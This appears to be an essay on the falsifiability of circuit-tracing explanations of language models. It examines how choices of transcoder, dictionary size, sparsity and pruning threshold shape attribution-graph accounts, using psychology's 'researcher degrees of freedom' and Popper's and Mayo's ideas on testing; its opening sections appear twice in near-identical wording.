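# Researcher degrees of freedom and the falsifiability of circuit-tracing accounts

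## Attribution graphs, analytic flexibility and risky predictions

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining how a language model arrived at a particular output. For a single prompt, it produces a graph of the model's internal parts and their influence on one another, which an analyst condenses into a short causal story. Researchers at Anthropic published the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

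An analyst makes many choices in turning an attribution graph into an explanation. Most of these choices are defensible, but the analyst could usually have chosen differently. Psychologists and statisticians have studied how this freedom affects published findings, and philosophers of science have debated what it takes for a claim to pass a test. We can use their ideas to ask whether a circuit-tracing account could have turned out wrong.

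### From a prompt to a graph

Most language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Each token's representation passes through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers use neurons to process the information at each position. Every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which is the input to later layers. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. This makes single neurons poor units of explanation.

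Circuit tracing works with features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that a trained dictionary picks out. Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a describable meaning, such as "Texas" or "the next word is a capital city". The dictionary is a transcoder, a sparse network trained to reproduce what one of the model's MLP layers does. It reads the residual stream x, computes feature activations a = f(W_enc · x), where f sets weak values to zero, and writes out W_dec · a as its estimate of the MLP's output. Training minimises the squared error of that estimate plus a penalty on feature activity, which keeps most features inactive most of the time. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), a feature writes to one layer only. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), it writes to its own layer and all later ones, so the estimate for a given layer sums contributions from features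 at that layer and every earlier one. Lindsey and colleagues used a CLT with 30 million features for Haiku.

Researchers replace the original model's MLP layers with transcoder features and study the resulting replacement model as a rough stand-in for the original. With the largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for a small 18-layer model, the replacement model matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of their test prompts. Reconstruction errors at one layer can also compound at the next.

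For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local* replacement model. At each layer, they add back the exact difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's estimate. They also freeze the attention patterns (which positions draw information from which) and the normalisation factors at their values in the original model on that prompt. The local replacement model then gives exactly the original's output, but this match holds by construction and would hold even for a bad transcoder, with larger corrections. They compare the situation to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may drift away from it elsewhere. Matching outputs doesn't establish what they call mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the replacement model uses the same mechanisms as the original.

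Freezing has a second use. It makes the direct effect of one feature on the next linear, so that contributions simply add up. The attribution graph records them. Its nodes are the features active on the prompt, the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs, and error nodes, which stand for the part of the model's activity that the transcoder failed to reproduce. An edge from a source s to a target t has the strength

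A = a_s · w_(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source on this prompt and w_(s→t) is the weight between the two: how much the target's input rises for each unit of source activation, summed over every linear route from one to the other, whether straight along the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads. To take invented numbers, if a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the edge is 2. The edges into a feature sum to its total input, before the threshold that decides whether it becomes active. An effect that reaches its target through at least one intermediate feature is a knock-on effect, and it shows up in the graph as a chain of edges.

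The graph has known gaps. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it there.

Even a short prompt can yield a graph with millions of edges, so the analyst prunes it. To do this, the analyst sets a pruning threshold, which is the share of total influence on the output that the retained nodes or edges must account for. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To make it readable, the analyst groups features into supernodes, names each supernode as one step in the account, and draws a diagram with a handful of boxes and arrows.

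### The Dallas graph

In the introductory example from Lindsey and colleagues, Haiku correctly completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training.

The researchers labelled the features in the graph and grouped them into supernodes with names such as "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They found that "capital" promotes "say a capital", which in turn promotes "say Austin". They summarised the main route as Dallas → Texas, then Texas + capital → Austin. They concluded that the model performs genuine two-step reasoning alongside "shortcut" reasoning.

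A later review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations describes the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma first activated "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, and other paths went straight from Dallas to Austin. This is some evidence that the pattern does not depend on one model or wording, but weaker evidence that it does not depend on the analyst, because the people reading the second graph knew what the first one had looked like.

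Reading an attribution graph takes more work than the finished diagram suggests. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* was written by an outsider who worked through the Dallas graph by printing out activations and annotating them by hand over several days.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

The standard account of the effects of analytic freedom comes from experimental psychology. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the name "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers leave open while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more observations, which to exclude, which conditions to compare and which variables to control for. For circuit tracing, it is useful to define the term slightly more broadly, as any defensible choice in analysis that stays open until the analyst has seen the data.

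## Attribution graphs, analytic flexibility and risky predictions

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining how a language model arrived at a particular output. For a single prompt, it produces a graph of how the model's internal parts influence one another, which an analyst then condenses into a short causal story. Researchers at Anthropic published the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

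An analyst makes many choices in turning an attribution graph into an explanation of what the model is doing, and most of these choices are defensible but few are forced. Psychologists and statisticians have studied how such freedom affects published findings, and philosophers of science have debated what it takes for a claim to have passed a test. We can use their ideas to ask whether a circuit-tracing account could have turned out wrong.

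### From a prompt to a graph

Most language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Each token's representation passes through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers use neurons to process the information at each position. Every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. Single neurons are poor units of explanation because they typically respond to several unrelated things. This probably happens because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

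Circuit tracing works with features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that a trained dictionary picks out. Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a describable meaning, such as "Texas" or "the next word is a capital city". The dictionary is a transcoder, a sparse network that learns to reproduce what one of the model's MLP layers does. It reads the residual stream x, computes feature activations a = f(W_enc · x), where f sets weak values to zero, and outputs W_dec · a as its estimate of the MLP's output. Training minimises the estimate's squared error plus a penalty on feature activity, which keeps most features inactive most of the time. A feature writes to only one layer in a per-layer transcoder (PLT), but to its own layer and all later ones in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT's estimate for a given layer therefore sums contributions from features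 at that layer and every earlier one. Lindsey and colleagues used a CLT with 30 million features for Haiku.

Researchers replace the original model's MLP layers with transcoder features and study the resulting replacement model as a rough stand-in for the original. With the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Ameisen and colleagues trained for a small 18-layer model, the replacement model matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of their test prompts. Reconstruction errors can also compound from layer to layer.

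For any one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model. At each layer, they add back the exact difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's estimate. They also freeze the attention patterns (which positions draw information from which) and the normalisation factors at their values in the original model on that prompt. The local replacement model then gives exactly the original's output, but this match holds by construction and would hold even for a bad transcoder, with larger corrections. They compare the situation to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may drift away from it elsewhere. The match does not guarantee mechanistic faithfulness, their term for the degree to which the replacement model uses the same mechanisms as the original.

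Freezing has a second use. It makes the direct effect of one feature on the next linear, so that contributions simply add up. The attribution graph records them. Its nodes are the features active on the prompt, the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs, and error nodes, which stand for the part of the model's activity that the transcoder failed to reproduce. An edge from a source s to a target t has the strength

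A = a_s · w_(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source on this prompt and w_(s→t) is the weight between the two: how much the target's input rises for each unit of source activation, summed over every linear route from one to the other, whether straight along the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads. To take invented numbers, if a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the edge is 2. The edges into a feature sum to its total input, before the threshold that decides whether it becomes active. An effect that reaches its target through at least one intermediate feature is a knock-on effect, and it appears in the graph as a chain of edges.

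An attribution graph has known gaps in what it explains. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also shows what information the model moved between positions but not why.

Even a short prompt can yield a graph with millions of edges. The analyst therefore prunes the graph using a pruning threshold, which is the share of total influence on the output that the retained nodes or edges must account for. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To make it readable, the analyst groups features into supernodes, names each supernode as one step in the account, and draws a diagram with a handful of boxes and arrows.

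### The Dallas graph

The introductory example in Lindsey and colleagues is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". A person would answer in two steps, working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. A model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training.

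The researchers labelled the features in the graph and formed supernodes with names such as "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They found that "capital" promotes "say a capital", which in turn promotes "say Austin". They summarised the main route as Dallas → Texas, then Texas + capital → Austin. They concluded that the model performs genuine two-step reasoning alongside "shortcut" reasoning.

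In a later review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations describe the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Given the words "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma first activated "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, while other paths went straight from Dallas to Austin. This is some evidence that the pattern does not depend on one model or wording. It is weaker evidence that the pattern does not depend on the analyst, because the Haiku graph was already public and readers of the second graph could know what to look for.

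The finished diagram doesn't show how much work it takes to interpret the graph. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* was written by an outsider who went through the Dallas graph manually, printing out activations and annotating them by hand over several days.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

The best-known demonstration of the effects of analytic freedom comes from experimental psychology. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more observations, which ones to exclude, which conditions to compare and which variables to control for. For circuit tracing, it is more useful to define the term generally, as defensible analytic choices that researchers leave open until they have seen the data.

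"False-Positive Psychology" shows the danger with a real experiment that supported a claim that cannot be true. Twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth and fathers' ages. After adjustment for father's age, the students who had heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger than those who had heard the instrumental, a statistically significant difference (p = .040). The participants were real and the statistics legitimate, but flexibility left out of the write-up made the result possible.

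Simmons and colleagues then measured the effect on 15,000 simulated samples of pure noise. At the conventional threshold, 5% of analyses of noise should produce a "significant" result. Letting the researcher choose between two outcome measures raised this to 9.5%, and each of three other common freedoms (adding observations after a first look, adding a control variable, dropping a condition) raised it to between 7.7% and 12.6%. Combining all four raised it to 60.7%. Researchers can make such choices in good faith. In about 30 published articles, they found that the cut-off for discarding reaction times as "too fast" ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and any of those cut-offs is easy to justify. They proposed that researchers disclose their choices, for instance by listing every variable and reporting every condition, including those that failed.

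Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that researchers do not rule out analytic flexibility by replying, as many do, that they ran only one analysis. They distinguished four procedures: (1) running a single fixed test; (2) choosing a test in advance from several; (3) running one test whose details depend on the data; and (4) running many tests and reporting the best. Critics seem to accuse researchers of the fourth, and researchers defend themselves as if they had done the second, but Gelman and Loken thought most were doing the third. One of their cases is a study reporting that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. The researchers combined the two colours after a pattern appeared in both, but a pattern in either colour alone would also have fitted the theory. Researchers feel that their choice of analysis was predetermined because they see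 only one dataset.

The same exercise works for the Dallas graph. If it had contained only the route through Texas, the natural account would have been that Haiku reasons in two steps. If it had contained only direct edges from Dallas to Austin, the account would have been that Haiku memorised the answer. It contained both, and the account is that two-step reasoning and memorisation coexist. Each account is sensible given its graph, and an analyst who wrote any of them would not feel they had made a choice.

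The false-positive rates from psychology do not apply to circuit tracing, though. Simmons and colleagues counted false positives from sampling noise, whereas a fixed model run on a fixed prompt produces essentially the same activations every time, and circuit diagrams have no p-values. Gelman and Loken also say that multiplicity matters much less where real differences are large and measurement error is small, which may be true of some circuits. Readers still have the same problem as in psychology, because someone shown one finished analysis cannot see which other analyses the same graph would have supported.

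A related practice is HARKing, or "hypothesizing after the results are known". Kerr (1998) coined the term in *HARKing* and defined it as presenting a hypothesis formed from the results as though it had come before them. Researchers dispute how much harm this does. Rubin (2019), in *The Costs of HARKing*, argued against Kerr's twelve potential costs, including the failure to meet Popper's standard of disconfirmability. *HARKing: From Misdiagnosis to Misprescription* sets out conditions under which the practice makes findings more reliable and others under which it makes them less reliable.

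The main circuit-tracing papers mostly avoid HARKing as Kerr defines it, because they are open about where their hypotheses come from. In one case, Lindsey and colleagues reported that they had expected Haiku to improvise the rhyme at the end of a couplet, but instead found features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the second line began. The graph contradicted their expectation, which counts against the suspicion that analysts find only what they already expect.

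All this depends on the distinction between exploratory work, which looks for a hypothesis, and confirmatory work, which tests one on evidence not used to form it. Gelman and Loken treat the studies they criticise as exploratory and allow that the claims might be true. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues make much the same distinction in interpretability research, between "unsupervised" methods that generate hypotheses and "supervised" ones that test them. They put attribution graphs in the first group and compare that stage to cataloguing the beaks of finches.

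### The choices between prompt and diagram

Taken in the order in which an analyst meets them, the open choices in circuit tracing are these:

1. The prompt: which behaviour to study, in what words, and later which cases to publish. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and call their published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample".
2. The replacement model: cross-layer features, per-layer features or even raw neurons, how many of them, and how strong a penalty on activity.
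3. The output to explain. The open-source library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe starts by default from the ten likeliest next tokens, or from as many as make up 95% of the probability if that is fewer. A user can change the number, or trace the difference between two tokens instead.
4. The pruning thresholds, one for nodes and one for edges. The worked example in Hanna and colleagues sets them at 0.8 and 0.95.
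5. The labels. An analyst can name a feature from the texts that activate it, from the tokens it promotes, or from the other features it connects to.
6. The supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group features by the contexts in which they fire, sometimes by their effect on the output and sometimes by their edges, depending on what matters "for the claim we are making about the mechanism".
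7. The diagram: which paths to draw. Ameisen and colleagues often leave out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features that register that the prompt is a maths problem.
8. The intervention, also called steering, in which the analyst changes the activation of features in the original model and observes what follows. Here the analyst decides which features to change, by how much, and over which layers.

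If each step had only two reasonable options, there would be 256 routes from a prompt to a published account. Many may well lead to the same account, but how many is an empirical question.

Some of the steps closely fit Gelman and Loken's scheme. When the grouping rule depends on the claim, and the claim comes from looking at the graph, the analysis depends on the data as in their third procedure. The choice of layers can amount to their fourth, since Ameisen and colleagues disclose that they typically try a range of layers and use the one with the largest effect. Simmons and colleagues asked for this kind of disclosure. It lets readers discount the result, but they have to guess by how much.

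### What would count as a test

Karl Popper began his answer to that question by contrasting theories he had encountered in Vienna in 1919. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (Popper, 1957), he recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child. Popper came to think that a theory that can explain every case gains no support from any of them. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly displaced during an eclipse. Nobody would have expected this otherwise, and a photograph without the displacement would have refuted the theory.

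Popper concluded that confirmations count only when they come from risky predictions. Here, a risky prediction means a stated result that would probably not occur if the account were false. Popper also warned that a theory's admirers can always rescue it after a prediction fails. Deriving a prediction usually requires auxiliary assumptions, so they can blame the failure on one of these and save the theory by adding or changing assumptions, but this makes the theory less testable.

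The philosopher Deborah Mayo turned the idea into a requirement on all evidence. According to Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, data support a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and, with high probability, would not have passed the test so well had it been false. The second condition applies to the whole procedure, including how the researcher chose the hypothesis. A researcher who selects the data or the hypothesis to get agreement can meet the first condition while failing the second. Mayo (2019), in an earlier piece also titled *Severe Testing*, gives a minimal version of the requirement, which is that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if little or nothing happened that would have refuted it.

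Mayo's opponents on this point include statisticians and philosophers who measure evidence with Bayes factors, the ratio of how probable the data are under one hypothesis to how probable they are under another. They hold that the evidence is the same whether someone proposed the hypothesis before or after seeing the data. In reply, Mayo draws on the statistician George Barnard, who observed that one can always construct a rival hypothesis under which things had to turn out exactly as they did. Such a hypothesis fits the data perfectly but has not been tested. She adds that a hypothesis may gain little support from fitting the data better than one rival does. For example, a single white swan refutes "all swans are black", but it hardly establishes that 90% of swans are white.

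Both points apply to the Dallas account. It is almost certain to agree with the graph, because the researchers wrote it by looking at the graph and would have written a different account for a different graph. The two would therefore agree whether or not Haiku works that way. There are also possibilities other than two-step reasoning and memorisation. For example, "Texas" features might become active on this prompt but contribute little to the original model's answer, which might come mostly from a process that the transcoder missed.

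The edge weights in an attribution graph come from a fixed calculation and would contradict many explanations of how the model handles the Dallas prompt, so a graph is a better source of hypotheses than a guess. But the edges only constrain explanations of the local replacement model. That model matches Haiku's output on the prompt by construction, so the match cannot show that Haiku computes it the same way. To test a claim about Haiku, a researcher has to derive a prediction that the graph did not already contain and check it in Haiku itself.

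The developers share this view. Lindsey and colleagues write that attribution graphs "provide hypotheses about mechanisms" in the underlying model, and call their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". Ameisen and colleagues say that researchers must validate the hypotheses with perturbation experiments. Lindsey and colleagues ran such experiments for the Dallas prompt by suppressing and swapping features in Haiku itself, and they report that they finalized their labels and groupings before measuring the results.

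## Choosing a replacement model and pruning the graph

After settling on a prompt, an analyst must choose which replacement model to trace and how much of the resulting graph to keep before reading any features. Papers give less space to these choices than to labels and diagrams, partly because the software has defaults for them. But the choices determine which features the analyst can examine. If the replacement model lacks a step, or pruning removes it, careful labelling can't recover it, and the analyst may never know it was a candidate.

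### Cross-layer or per-layer features

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders for their 18-layer model, with 10 million features each, and compared the graphs. Among other things, they measured path length, the average number of edges between the prompt's tokens and the output, with stronger paths counting for more. On a prompt that asks for an analogy between capital cities, the average was 2.3 for the cross-layer graph and 3.7 for the per-layer graph. Shorter paths are easier to understand because the analyst has fewer edges to interpret.

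They illustrate the source of the extra length with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". The per-layer graph contains a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapses these into features at layer 1.

The seven steps may be clutter. In many models the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so information from an early layer becomes relatively faint unless later layers write it again. A per-layer transcoder needs a new feature for each rewrite, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one feature that writes to all the later layers. If the Copenhagen features only keep the signal for "Copenhagen" from fading, the shorter graph is a fair summary.

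However, the per-layer graph also has a Copenhagen-to-Denmark step, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features keep reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model does the same thing, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful here. There is now some evidence from other cases that cross-layer transcoders skip steps the original model takes. Per-layer transcoders have a different weakness. When the dictionary lacks one feature in a long chain, the analyst can't trace the path any further back.

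The type of transcoder limits what a graph can test. Suppose someone claims that the model gets from Copenhagen to Denmark in a single step. A cross-layer graph could easily show one step even if the claim were false, because its features can skip the layers where the other steps would be. A per-layer graph could likewise give misleading support to a claim that the model needs seven steps, because it tends to show a chain wherever information merely persists. Neither claim has passed a severe test in Mayo's sense. A claim about which concepts are involved is better supported if both types of graph contain those concepts.

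### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues also measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Their replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. Their completeness score gives partial credit. It is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output.

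On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the replacement score was 0.61 for the cross-layer graph and 0.37 for the per-layer graph. The completeness scores were much closer, at 0.80 and 0.78.

Path length probably explains much of this discrepancy. If error nodes supply a tenth of the input to every node, completeness is 0.9 regardless of path length. The replacement score counts only paths that avoid error nodes at every step, so it is 0.81 if all paths have two steps and 0.66 if they all have four. The similar completeness scores suggest that the two types explain each step about equally well, and that the cross-layer graph has fewer steps to explain. Having fewer steps is an advantage if the missing steps are redundant, but if the original model takes those steps, the cross-layer transcoder scores higher for omitting them.

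A more direct comparison is to disturb the replacement model and the original in the same way and check whether they respond alike. Ameisen and colleagues found that both types of replacement model matched the direction of the original's response about equally well. The per-layer model had the smaller error one layer after the disturbance, but with the largest dictionaries its errors accumulated slightly faster over later layers.

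Other groups have mostly found a modest advantage for cross-layer transcoders. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained both types for GPT-2, an older small model, with roughly equal numbers of parameters. The cross-layer versions generally had higher replacement scores across 260 prompts, but the per-layer ones were "not dramatically worse". In image models, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two types preserve the original model's performance about equally well. Both do well when they replace late layers and badly when they replace every layer. The paper uses cross-layer transcoders for its later analysis because only they give the explicit contributions from one layer to another that the analysis needs. That is a sensible reason, but it isn't evidence that they are closer to the original model's mechanism.

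Many analysts use whichever replacement model someone else has already trained. For a model with L layers, a cross-layer transcoder has about L/2 times as many decoder weights per feature as a per-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a 2-million-feature cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and that training a 5-million-feature version for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma would take about 3,844 hours. The documentation for Hanna and colleagues' library lists one per-layer transcoder set and two cross-layer sets for Gemma-2-2B, only per-layer sets for the Qwen-3 models, and only a cross-layer set for GPT-OSS (20B).

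When a model has several sets of transcoders, researchers can choose which to use. Hanna and colleagues traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B with a cross-layer transcoder of 2.5 million features. In the same paper, they traced a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan in the same model with per-layer transcoders, noting that they could have used the cross-layer ones. They show only one graph for each prompt, so readers can't see whether either account depends on the choice of transcoder.

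A newer option is to replace the attention layers as well. Neuronpedia, a website where users generate and share attribution graphs, now supports "Complete Replacement Models" for Qwen3-1.7B. These models, from the OpenMOSS research group, add attention features to the transcoder features. An analyst studying Qwen3-1.7B can therefore choose a graph meant to explain why information moved between positions. One of the example graphs is for the Dallas prompt.

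### Dictionary size and sparsity

The next choice is how many features the dictionary should have. Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 300,000 and 10 million features for the 18-layer model. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the model's activity more accurately and had more interpretable features. The largest had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an average of 88 active features per token. For the largest Haiku dictionary, the figures were 21.7% and 235.

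Larger dictionaries also have more specific features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. They found none, and features became less general as the dictionary grew. The largest dictionaries also showed signs of responding slightly less like the original model when perturbed. Using the largest available dictionary is therefore a reasonable way to reduce error nodes, but it isn't clearly right for every question. A general step in the model's reasoning might appear as one feature in a small dictionary and as a dozen narrow ones in a large one.

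Sparsity is the choice that most directly affects how the graphs look. Ameisen and colleagues generally aimed for an average number of active features in the low hundreds, "based on preliminary investigation of what produced interpretable results" in their interface. Graphs have to be readable to be useful, but because they tuned the dictionary partly for readability, a readable graph is weak evidence that the model itself computes in neat steps.

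An independent replication, *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* by the interpretability company Goodfire, reported similar figures. Its best cross-layer transcoder averaged 79 active features per token and matched the original model's predicted token 59% of the time. Goodfire used such transcoders to study how GPT-2 picks a later year when completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". According to Lindsey and colleagues' review, the resulting account differs somewhat from an earlier account of the same mechanism, especially because some features respond only to very particular years. They think this is probably because of how sparse transcoders learn to represent a computation.

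No single score settles these questions, because the available scores can disagree. Lindsey and colleagues trained a set of per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 further to bring the replacement model's output closer to the original's. The gap in output (measured as KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical) fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. Training on the replacement score directly doesn't seem to solve the problem. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, a library for training cross-layer transcoders, report that this gave unstable and noisy results. They reach replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These figures are much higher than Ameisen and colleagues' 0.61 and 0.80, but the models and prompts are different, so they don't show that the dictionaries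 are better.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that training for sparsity and pruning afterwards partly substitute for each other. For a given final graph size, they got the best replacement scores from dictionaries with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as they wanted to keep, then pruned the rest. Following this advice gives a better graph, but one that depends more on the pruning rule.

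### How pruning works

Most tools use the algorithm from Ameisen and colleagues or a variation on it. It first removes nodes and then removes edges among the nodes that remain:

1. Put the edge strengths in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source, and replace every strength with its absolute value.
2. Divide each row by its sum. Each entry is now the share of a target's input that comes from one source.
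3. Add up the paths of every length. A contains the direct effects, A² the two-step effects, and so on, and the sum A + A² + A³ + … equals B = (I − A)^-1 − I, where I is the identity matrix.
4. Take the rows of B for the candidate outputs and average them, weighting each output by its probability. This gives every node an influence score.
5. Rank the nodes by influence, divide by the total, and keep nodes from the top of the list until their cumulative share reaches the node threshold (0.8 by default).
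6. Recalculate influence in the smaller graph. Score each edge by its share of the target's input times the target's influence, and keep the top edges up to a second threshold (0.98 by default).

A small invented version of the Dallas graph illustrates the first four steps. Suppose the output "Austin" receives 6 units from a "say Austin" feature and 2 directly from the token "Dallas". "Say Austin" receives 3 from "Texas" and 1 from an error node. "Texas" receives 4 from "Dallas" and −1 from another error node.

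"Say Austin" supplies 6 of the 8 units that reach the output, so its influence is 0.75. "Texas" supplies three quarters of the input to "say Austin", so its influence is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. "Dallas" has 0.25 from its direct edge plus 0.56 × 0.8 through "Texas", for a total of 0.70. The remaining 0.30 starts at the error nodes, so the replacement score is 0.70.

The influence scores of all these nodes add up to 2.31, the average number of steps from the output back to a token or error node, because a path counts once for every node it passes through. So keeping 80% of total influence is not the same as explaining 80% of the output, and Ameisen and colleagues offer that reading only "very roughly speaking". As a result, the same threshold can have different effects on different replacement models. A node that lies on every path has about 43% of total influence if paths average 2.3 steps,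 but 27% if they average 3.7.

Some evidence supports ranking by influence. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature, one at a time, on 20 prompts and measured how much the original model's output changed. Influence predicted the size of the change best, followed by direct edge strength and then the feature's activation. But this result doesn't establish where an analyst should stop pruning.

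### What absolute values hide

After the first step of the algorithm, a feature that strongly suppresses the output looks the same as one that strongly promotes it. Effects that cancel are a bigger problem. If a feature raises the probability of "Austin" along one route and lowers it equally along another, its net effect is zero, but the algorithm adds the sizes of the two effects, so the feature may rank near the top. An analyst could then build an account around a feature that makes no difference to the answer.

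The edges' original signs are still available after pruning. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", basketball features have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football". An analyst can check the signs along a path, but the ranking that determined which paths survived ignored them. This is easy to overlook. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), for example, defines influence as a "signed" contribution but cites Ameisen and colleagues' procedure, which takes absolute values.

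Ameisen and colleagues mention the simple alternative of setting negative edges to zero. In the invented Dallas graph, this removes the −1 from the error node, so all the input to "Texas" now comes from "Dallas". The influence of "Dallas" and the replacement score both rise from 0.70 to 0.81, although the model and the transcoder have not changed. Setting negative edges to zero also has the obvious drawback of removing suppression from the ranking altogether.

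### Where to cut

Ameisen and colleagues published results at four node thresholds for one prompt, an acronym that the model completes as "IASG":

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

These scores count pruned nodes as errors, so completeness falls as the graph shrinks. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 removes more than three quarters of the nodes and reduces completeness by 0.17, which seems worthwhile for a human reader. But each additional node adds less completeness than the one before, with no natural stopping point in the table, so someone could reasonably choose any of the four thresholds. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds "arbitrary" and say they made it manually, to keep important paths while making graphs small enough to interpret.

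An arbitrary threshold does no harm if the account would be the same at any reasonable value. To see how it could matter, consider an invented graph with seven nodes, of which the fourth is "Texas":

| Node | Share of influence | Cumulative share | Kept at 0.8 | Kept at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.65 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.77 | yes | yes |
| 4 ("Texas") | 0.08 | 0.85 | no | yes |
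| 5 | 0.06 | 0.91 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.96 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.04 | 1.00 | no | no |

At a pruning threshold of 0.8, the analyst sees no "Texas" feature and might conclude that the model memorised the answer. At 0.9 the feature appears, and the natural interpretation is that the model reasons in two steps. The interface Hanna and colleagues describe lets users adjust the filtering while viewing the graph. Someone who expects two-step reasoning can therefore add nodes until "Texas" appears, while someone who expects memorisation can stop before it does. Unless the threshold is fixed, this graph can't rule out either explanation.

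This problem affects the account without an intermediate step more than the account with one. Pruning can't create "Texas", so an analyst who finds it at 0.9 has found something that is active in the replacement model, though perhaps unimportant. But an analyst who sees no intermediate step in a pruned graph may have cut it out. A claim that the step is absent has to be checked against the unpruned graph, and even there the missing step could be contained in an error node.

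The pruned graph also depends on how a paper treats the node that crosses the threshold, so two papers that both report a threshold of 0.8 can keep different nodes. The pseudocode in Ameisen and colleagues keeps nodes whose cumulative share is at most 0.8, so it drops "Texas", which takes the total from 0.77 to 0.85. (For edges, it keeps the one that crosses.) *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses Hanna and colleagues' library, instead describes taking the smallest number of top nodes that add up to 80%, which would keep "Texas".

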